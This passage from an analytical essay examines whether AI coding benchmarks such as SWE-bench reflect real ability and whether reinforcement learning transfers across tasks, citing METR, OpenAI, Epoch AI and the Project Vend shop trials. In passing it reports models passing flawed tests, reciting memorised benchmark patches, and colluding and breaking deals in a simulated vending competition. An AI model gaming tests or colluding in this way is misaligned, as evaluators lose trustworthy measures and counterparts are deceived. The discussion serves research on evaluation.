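METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these two standards. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems, written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

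Maintainers' decisions to accept a patch are partly a matter of taste, so METR also gave them 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the comparable test score, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points lower.

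Many of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't properly fix the reported bug, even though they had passed every test.

Test scores can also overstate or understate the improvement from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, compared with 51 for its predecessor Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Most of the gain came from patches that passed the tests but that the maintainers rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed on 63 problems, just three more than Opus 4, but wrote noticeably better code.

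METR also found that acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is only weak evidence that the gap is widening. When METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't the top model on this benchmark when it came out, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a very large margin of error.

The study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and METR thinks better instructions would fix many of the problems. However, METR also asked maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests, which they would normally expect with a patch, and this favoured the models. The study covers only three projects and no model newer than Sonnet 4.5. Two newer tests, FrontierCode and the Remote Labor Index, come closer to measuring whether a maintainer or a client would accept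 the work.

METR suggests that the gap between benchmark scores and real ability may help explain its surprising finding in early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The best models at the time could already solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

METR found tests that accepted bad patches, and OpenAI found tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected good ones. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from an older benchmark. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were responsible for the slow progress.

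OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about one in six problems in the whole benchmark.

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. A model that fixed the fault perfectly but chose another name would fail.
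- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

A model can pass a test like this if it has memorised the original patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a specific new setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included information from the project's release notes about when that setting was added.

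OpenAI looked for more cases by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, with up to 15 turns to draw out memorised details. Each model could reproduce some of the original patches or descriptions. Gemini could recall the details of one fix from the problem's identification number alone. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

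The audit shows that this benchmark could no longer reliably distinguish between the best models, but it does not show how many points any model gained from memory. The 59.4% figure also applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, where we would expect faulty tests to be more common.

METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found an acceptable one for only 1 of 27 problems. But a faulty test still gives the right result when it fails a bad patch, and a maintainer may reject a patch that works but is badly written. METR's sample was also small and came from only three of the 12 projects.

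OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark Microsoft used to compare its model with its rivals'. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported similar faults in SWE-Bench Pro and traced them to the way people work on open-source projects. Maintainers and contributors often discuss a bug at length before agreeing on a fix, then write tests for that particular fix. The original bug report, the finished code and the tests therefore don't always fit together as a benchmark problem.

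### From more code to more software

Even a patch that a maintainer accepts may never reach a user. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they took up three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work on a task alone.

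The economists matched each developer with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. They chose the previous year because many developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. They then compared how the two developers' output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after the first one adopted the tool.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Agents under supervision |
|---|---|---|
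| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

With all three generations of tools together, commits rose by as much as 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The tools would look six times as helpful judged by commits as they would judged by releases.

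Busy developers may be more likely to try new tools, which could exaggerate the effect. To check, the economists ran the same comparison on two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. This suggests supervised agents caused most of the 109% increase.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it with other work and decide what to release. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this human effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (At 0, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.) Under the formula they fitted to the autocomplete results, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59% if people put in no more effort there. They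 stress that the model is highly simplified.

Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

This is good evidence that counting code overstates how much finished software people get from AI, but it doesn't show that the code is bad. The developers may have lacked time to test and polish their apps, or customers may not have found them. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, and they had no data on the software that companies write for their own use. Their estimates for releases cover only developers who had released software shortly before adopting an AI tool.

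A laboratory could therefore fix every fault in its coding tests and still see only a modest increase in released software. The size of the gap also depends on which parts of the work AI can do. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72%, about twice the increase in commits, probably because they can open pull requests themselves. They couldn't publish releases, so the economists reported no effect on releases for them.

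## Whether models become good only at what is measured

Training a model to fix software may also make it better at planning a trip or worse at writing a letter. Reed's argument depends on the gains being limited to tasks similar to those used in training, so that each kind of work needs its own training tasks and graders.

People who say that models become good only at what is measured may mean that other abilities don't improve at all, which one clear case of transfer would refute. They may instead mean that measured abilities improve most, which allows for a good deal of transfer. This milder claim would still support Reed's argument. If programming practice adds 20 points to a model's programming score and 2 points to its score on legal work, a company that wants a good AI lawyer will have to find something else to train it on.

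The milder claim is harder to test, because a percentage point on one test is not equivalent to a percentage point on another. A rise from 40% to 50% on a law test removes a sixth of the errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% on a programming test removes half of them. Whether law or programming improved more depends on whether we compare the points gained or the share of errors removed.

Unmeasured ability is also hard to study, since nobody can say how much an ability has improved without measuring it. Researchers can test an ability that the developer neither trained nor tested, but outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on. A model that writes good crossword clues may have learned the skill from other kinds of writing or from training on 50,000 crosswords. The most informative experiments therefore use smaller, openly available models, which researchers can train on tasks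 they choose.

### Verifier's law

The best-known argument for the premise is Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. According to his "verifier's law", the easier it is to verify the result of a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in proportion. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

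1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A grader can check a solution in seconds.
3. A grader can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The grader's verdict closely follows the quality of the solution.
5. The grader can rank solutions from better to worse.

Wei's main reason is that a model learns most when it can make many attempts and get a lot of information from each. A grader that takes two seconds per solution and handles 1,000 at once can grade about 43 million attempts a day. Wei's example of something slow to test is a new diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

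People can sometimes make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing tests for a program or an answer key for a mathematics competition.

Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a problem, scores them and builds on the best. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. Mathematicians want the answer to this particular problem, so it doesn't matter whether what the system learns transfers to others.

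As evidence for the law, Wei points out that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of them. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. We therefore have few records of AI's progress on tasks that are hard to check, and can't easily compare it with progress on tasks that are easy to check. Wei also expects the law to produce a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. But the law concerns what developers can train directly, so the jagged edge follows only if training on verifiable tasks does little to improve AI at the rest.

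Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argues that verifiability is the best guide to which jobs AI will do well, because it determines what AI can "practice". In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he says this practice requires an environment where a model can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get a reward.

Even verifier's law depends on some transfer. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with a way to check the answer, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that a grader can check only with privileged information, such as an answer key. A student who asks a model for help with a new mathematics problem has no answer key, so the model has to apply what it learned from problems that had one.

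There is good evidence that it can. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a lower limit on how well a trained model will do on new problems from the same source. Their proof relies on the fact that a small change to a model can't store many memorised answers. If the grader gives 0 or 1 and the model makes many attempts at each problem, its success rate on new problems is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than its rate on the practice problems minus about

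√[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*].

Here *m* is the number of practice problems and *C* is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the weights. With 10,000 problems, a change of 100 bits and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is about 6 percentage points below the practice score. With a change of 10,000 bits it is 59 points below, which is nearly useless. Zhu and colleagues therefore compressed the effects of training into changes of very few bits. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the original models and within 6–11% of the trained models' accuracy.

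This shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it wasn't trained on, but only if they are of the same kind as the training problems. Zhu and colleagues can also give a guarantee for a different kind of problem, such as legal questions for a model trained on mathematics, but they need a set of graded legal questions to do it, so the ability still has to be measured.

### When checking is harder than producing

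Wei acknowledges that checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking somebody else's sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. In a more extreme example from computer science, it is easy to write a program that stops after one step, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

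A grader can sometimes get round this by rejecting whatever it can't check. If a model submits a program so tangled that nobody can tell whether it works, an engineer can ask for a simpler one. Some good solutions are rejected this way, but the model is rewarded only for work that can be checked. This doesn't help with the bison diet, because people's health changes slowly however clearly the proposal is written.

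People also overlook faults. The author of the essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* expects that close research into almost any ordinary household item, such as a keyboard, a water bottle or a refrigerator, would reveal flaws that make life worse and would be worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. This is a personal judgment rather than a survey result, but Erdil's pop-up window, which closes when someone drags the mouse too far, is a flaw of this kind.

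If checking is often this hard, people can measure fewer abilities than verifier's law might suggest, and a model trained on the available measures may become good only at what graders notice. Transfer then matters even more, because a model that learned to reason well from problems with clear answers might also propose excellent diets. Testing those diets would still take years.

### Practice inspired by the tests

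Ilya Sutskever, who helped to build AlexNet and now runs the AI company SSI, gave a much-discussed account of models' uneven ability in a November 2025 interview, Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evals while making elementary mistakes. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and the model apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises again and brings back the first bug.

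Sutskever suggested two explanations for why models score better on evals than their usefulness would suggest. One, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The other concerns how researchers choose training tasks. In pretraining they didn't have to choose, because they used all the text they could get, and models improved more or less uniformly at everything. In reinforcement learning they have to decide which environments to build. Sutskever thinks they choose training that would help with the evals, often inadvertently, because they want good scores at launch. If models also generalise poorly, they will be less useful than their scores suggest. Patel replied that the real reward hackers, meaning those who exploit a flawed score, are the researchers who focus too much on the evals.

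Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that today's models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

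Sutskever's analogy compares two students with different talents. The student who does very well after 100 hours was probably more able already, so we can't infer that the other student's extra practice did harm, or even that it failed to help with other work. Sutskever would accept part of this, since he says the 100-hour student has an "it" factor that models lack. He also offers no measurements to support his diagnosis, and his own company is looking for a better way to make models generalise.

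Reed attributes models' uneven ability to pretraining text that describes most tasks without recording anyone doing them. He suggests asking a model for advice on Dominion, a card game with many strategy guides online. He says Claude writes persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it. This is one player's impression, but it fits his comparison of language models to a hypothetical AlphaZero trained on chess commentary.

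But uneven ability doesn't show that transfer is weak. Suppose programming practice raises a model's programming score from 60% to 90% and its score at the card game Dominion from 20% to 40%. The model has become more uneven, because the gap has grown from 40 points to 50, even though its Dominion score has doubled. To tell whether anything transferred, we need to know how each ability changed, not just the gap between them.

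### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which looks like strong evidence that they do not become good only at what is measured. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 means that they rank the same models in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. The median is 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding, which is not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) likewise found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive for models from 2019 to 2025.

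People's scores on different tests of mental ability are correlated too, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, according to the research that *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024) reviews. A stronger correlation among models doesn't show that models are more general than people, because when a set of models spans several years, the newer ones tend to be better at most tasks. Similarly, if a school gave the same reading and long-jump tests to pupils aged from 5 to 15, the two sets of scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both.

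An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Two laboratories each release a model in 2023, 2024 and 2025. One laboratory cares more about mathematics and the other about law.

| Year | Laboratory | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A | 20 | 34 |
| 2023 | B | 24 | 30 |
| 2024 | A | 50 | 54 |
| 2024 | B | 54 | 50 |
| 2025 | A | 80 | 74 |
| 2025 | B | 84 | 70 |

In each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. The rank correlation across all six models is still 0.83, because both laboratories improved both abilities every year. They might have used separate teams and training data for each ability, so the correlation does not show that improving one improves the other. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own figures.

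Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One such sum, with similar positive weights on many benchmarks, accounts for about half of the variation. Epoch AI describes two worlds in which this could happen, and the scores would look much the same in either. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on all of them because customers want them all.

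The second-largest pattern slightly supports the contingent world. The models at one end of it, Anthropic's Claude models, were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without making a similar effort in mathematics, and its models of that period were not exceptional at mathematics. However, the pattern was only borderline significant, and researchers disagree about whether such structure exists. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three separate factors in models' scores and another that found only one.

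In a contingent world, AI could still improve at nearly everything as long as developers kept paying for it. But Epoch AI argues that gains in one area would bring little improvement elsewhere, so each percentage point on each benchmark would need its own data and computing power.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Controlled experiments can distinguish these possibilities better than correlations can. A researcher trains a model on one subject and tests it on others before and after training. Many of these experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples.

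*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could handle a change in a task's rules. In one game, the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, so a king, a queen and two 2s gave 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same cards needed a solution such as 13 + 12 − 2/2. Reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while imitation lowered it to 3.4%.

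The difference was far greater in a city navigation task. The model trained with compass directions, but the test used "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%. Imitation reduced it to 1.3%, presumably because the model kept giving compass directions. So how developers train a model can matter as much as what they train it on. But the card game remains the same game when its values change, so these results provide little evidence about whether practising it would help with anything else.

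In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer, and the other by imitating a larger model's solutions.

| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
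| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

The two copies did almost equally well in mathematics, but one improved on every other test in the table, while the other lost 27 points at following instructions. A laboratory that tested only mathematics would hardly have noticed the difference. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that excelled at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over much more consistently.

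Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The original Qwen model had learned to continue text but not to answer questions, so almost any training might help it to give an answer that a grader can read. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), for example, the untrained model got only 13% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, largely because it didn't put its answers in the required format. Imitating examples from a different mathematical task raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning on that task raised it to 65%. Comparing only the first and last scores would overstate transfer, because many of the 52 points gained came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

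In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked whether models become good only at what is measured. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies practised on problems with known answers, and another on open-ended conversation graded by a reward model trained on human preferences. The tests included HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares a model's conversational answers with those of another model.

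| Training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, checked against answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Questions from many subjects, checked against answers | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Conversation, graded by a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Mathematics practice raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Conversation practice improved mathematics nearly as much as mathematics practice did, even though the grader never saw a correct answer. Only 1.8% of the original model's attempts on MATH-500 had badly formatted answers, so most of that gain came from better reasoning.

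These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that only measured abilities improve, but they fit the milder claim quite well. The copies trained on checkable answers improved at conversation but remained much worse at it than the copy trained on conversation. In mathematics and programming, what a model practised made little difference. Conversation, the hardest of these abilities to verify, therefore most needed its own training. This gives some reason to doubt that training on mathematics and code will be enough to develop other abilities.

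However, the conversation experiment may have measured mathematical ability indirectly, since Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself favour correct reasoning. Practice on questions from many subjects lowered the graduate-level science score from 43.4% to 38.9%.

### Where transfer fails

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on six areas, one at a time, using 3,000 tasks from each. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when they practised almost any of the other areas. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and answering questions about tables only when they practised each of these directly.

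Cheng and colleagues think pretraining explains this. The web contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so a model may already have much of the relevant knowledge and need only a little practice of some kind to use it. It has seen far fewer logic puzzles. The researchers didn't measure how much of each subject was in the pretraining text, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, it partly supports Reed. Practice on other tasks could help a model do work that people have recorded in detail, but the model would need direct practice for work that they haven't.

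Training in other areas raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on hard ones. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mostly hard mathematics problems instead of a mixture, its score on competition mathematics rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A team that tracked only the mathematics scores would have adopted the harder problems without seeing the decline in programming.

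*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared 18 openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects used in that training and fell by 3.19 points in others. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.12 points in coding and lost 23.31 in other subjects.

Because these models differed in many ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. Training on mathematics improved programming and vice versa, but neither helped much with law, finance or medicine. The researchers suggest that skills transfer between tasks that need similar reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by strict steps, while a legal question may depend on how one reads a long and ambiguous document.

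Hu's results may differ from Huan's and Yin's partly because the models had different prior training. Huan and Yin began with models that had only been pretrained, which had a lot to gain from any practice at answering questions. Most of Hu's models had already learned to follow instructions. A laboratory adding one more batch of environments to a finished model is closer to Hu's situation, so it may be better guided by Hu's smaller and less reliable gains.

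### Transfer between longer tasks

The experiments on mathematics and code mostly used questions that a model answers in a single response. In longer tasks, a model might also learn general habits of work, such as checking a result before submitting it. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and web browsers. None of the tasks involved software engineering. The model first imitated successful attempts by a stronger model, then practised the same tasks by reinforcement learning.

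The model's score on new office tasks of the kind it was trained on rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. It gained about a third as many points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, rising from 20.5% to 26.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, it gained about a sixth as many, rising from 44.9% to 47.7%.

Mehta and colleagues then compared how the model worked on 731 software tasks before and after training. After training, it ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It looked up the same information less often, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. These look like useful habits that office work could teach. However, the model may have picked up some of them by imitating a stronger model's attempts, and the stronger model could have learned them from programming. Mehta and colleagues did not separate the effects of imitation and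 reinforcement learning, and they ran the experiment only once. They also work for Surge AI, which sells training data and would benefit if a few hundred tasks could improve a model broadly.

Training on other long tasks has produced smaller gains and some severe losses. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training in one environment usually improved performance in others modestly. But when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a simple grid of rooms, its score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.59 to 10.25.

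BabyAI may have been too simple to teach anything useful about shopping. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that models transferred more from environments that gave them a lot of information to process and required longer plans. Adding a few irrelevant details without changing the task also helped. A shopping exercise might mention the weather, for example, so that the model has to learn what to ignore. If this holds for larger models, developers could get more transfer by making their environments messier, and wouldn't have to build one for every job.

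### Proteins and a simulated humanoid

Two results from November 2026 look like transfer on a much larger scale. OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Researchers usually use specialised biology models to design proteins. The new proteins were meant to bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do, and about 11% did so in laboratory tests, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. The testing company Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

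Few people would have guessed that a model built to process text could do either, but a general-purpose model may still have practised these tasks in training. OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, which could include protein databases, exercises in molecular design, or thousands of hours in robot simulators. The results are impressive cases of transfer if the data includes nothing of this kind, but otherwise they show what direct practice can achieve. Epoch AI had the same problem when it looked for a way to tell its deep world from its contingent one. It proposed testing models on something unusual, but noted that nobody outside the laboratories knows what is unusual for a given model.

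The 11% in the protein result measures a combination of systems, because specialised models helped to supply the amino acid sequences and to choose which candidates to test. Even if OpenAI never trained GPT-6 on biology, the model did much of the work by writing code, which AI laboratories train models to do, and measure, more than almost anything else. Programming skill may carry over to other fields, such as biology, more because so much of the work there now runs on software than because programming teaches a model to think like a biologist.

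A developer could settle the matter by training one copy of a model on all the data and another on the same data without any material on proteins or robots, then comparing them on these tasks. This would be expensive at full size but feasible with a small model. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for either task.

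## What deployment supplies that a laboratory lacks

If a kind of work needs its own practice, somebody has to find the practice material. Reed argues that AI companies need deployment "as a source of problems", but a company can learn several different things from putting its model to work:

- tasks that nobody had thought to list
- records of how people do a job
- verdicts on whether an attempt succeeded
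- preferences that people form only when they have to choose

Suppose a hotel uses a model to answer its emails. The hotel may discover that guests ask about bringing parrots, collect its receptionists' best replies, see which answers lead to bookings, and learn whether guests prefer chatty or brief replies. The model's developer could have obtained some of this information without deploying it.

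### Tasks nobody had listed

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has tried the same job in simulation and in reality. In its Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. In spring 2025 Andon and Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon's staff did the physical work.

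Claude's shop lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted cubes too, and Claude sold the cubes at a loss.

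A careful designer could have tested beforehand whether a model checks its costs, but hardly anyone would have anticipated a craze for tungsten cubes. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes more surprises from a later trial. An engineer asked Claude to lock in a price for a large amount of onions to be delivered in January, and Claude was ready to agree until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Andon has since opened an AI-run café in Stockholm. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) recounts that the AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove.

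By the end of the later trial, the shop rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic had switched to newer models but had not trained one to be a shopkeeper. Its staff also reviewed what had gone wrong, gave Claude better tools and made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. They learned this from a few vending machines in three cities, a far smaller scale than deployment throughout the economy.

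Once somebody has found a problem, a simulation can include it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a new version of the simulation that draws on the real shops and includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each model runs the business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has left, averaged over five attempts. A real shop would take five years to produce as many results.

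Reed, citing the writer Scott Alexander, suggests that only opening a real restaurant can show whether a new model is better at running restaurants. The vending results give this view some support, because results from the simulation and the real machine seem to differ. Andon estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the simulated year, and Epoch AI notes that even the best models make only a small fraction of that. Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that three models competed on the same street in a harder version in August 2026, and the winner finished with an average of $11,182.

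Yet Lukas Petersson, Andon's chief executive, said in June 2026 that the real office machine was doing so well that he doubted people could do much better. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, adds that shops and cafés were proving messier. The office machine may simply be an easier business, with friendly customers and no competitor next door. The $63,000 is also Andon's own estimate of what people could do, and Petersson has an interest in making AI managers sound impressive. Still, someone who had seen only the simulation results might have expected the models to do worse with the real machine.

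Rare problems are harder to find than common ones. Mechanize tests models by giving them 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The models can compare their programs with a perfect reference program, but none of them tests its own by playing the games. Their programs usually start a game correctly, then go wrong during play. Erdil says that after developers fix the obvious faults in software like this, the remaining ones appear once in a million or even a billion frames.

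One person playing nonstop at 60 frames a second would take about six months to produce a billion frames, while ten thousand players would take about half an hour. Erdil concludes that beyond a certain point developers need bug reports from users. His company sells training environments to laboratories, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for users.

A laboratory could instead run 10,000 copies of the program with automated players and use the reference program to catch errors. That would work only if the automated players did the odd things that people do. In another of Erdil's examples, someone forgets what they last copied and pastes an enormous document into a password box.

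Any list of tasks may also go out of date. Reed credits the AI researcher Herbie Bradley with the idea that the mix of tasks in the economy shifts as people deploy AI. Suppose a model can handle 95% of a company's routine enquiries and 40% of its difficult ones. If 70% of enquiries are routine, the model handles 78.5% of all enquiries. The company then uses AI to improve its website, so customers answer routine questions themselves, and routine enquiries fall to 30% of the total. The same model now handles only 56.5%, and the old records contain too few examples of the work that remains.

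Demirer and colleagues found something similar in programming, where tools that wrote more code left people with more of it to review. But Reed mentions Bradley's idea only as a possibility and offers no measurements. Even if the idea is right, a laboratory could see the change without deploying its own model, by studying the work left over at companies that use a competitor's.

### Records of how work is done

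Language models learned from the web, but no comparable collection of robots' movements exists. Robotics researchers therefore often use surrogate data, such as simulations, videos of people, and recordings of people using hand-held grippers. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues against relying on such data.

Surrogate data, such as simulations or videos of people, helps a robot only where it resembles what the robot will meet in reality. Levine thinks this overlap shrinks as models improve, because a more capable model is better at distinguishing surrogate data from real data. It may learn to do one thing in simulation and another in a real kitchen. Engineers can hide the differences, for example by blanking out the human hand in a video, but this also removes information the model could have used. Levine accepts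 surrogate data as a supplement to data from real robots, but not as a replacement.

One reader replied that the real thing is obviously the best thing to train on, and that Levine should have asked how much of it a robot needs. Tennis players, for example, develop most of their skill through drills before moving on to strong opponents. Levine answered that many readers had called the essay obvious, but half meant it was obviously right and half meant it was obviously wrong.

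The reader's question about how much real practice robots need matters more for AI companies than whether real data is best. If a robot needs one hour of real practice for every hundred in simulation, a laboratory could manage with a room full of robots. If it needs fifty hours, the laboratory may have to put thousands of robots to work for customers. Training models on increasing proportions of simulated data, as another reader suggested, would test Levine's claim directly by showing whether their performance falls.

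Levine hopes that robots will collect the records themselves. He told Patel that he thinks less about when robotics will be finished than about when the "flywheel" starts, meaning when robots become useful enough to work in the world and improve from their experience. A company can reach that point sooner by giving its robot a narrower job. Even a small deployment, such as robots that only fold towels in ten laundries, would collect real data.

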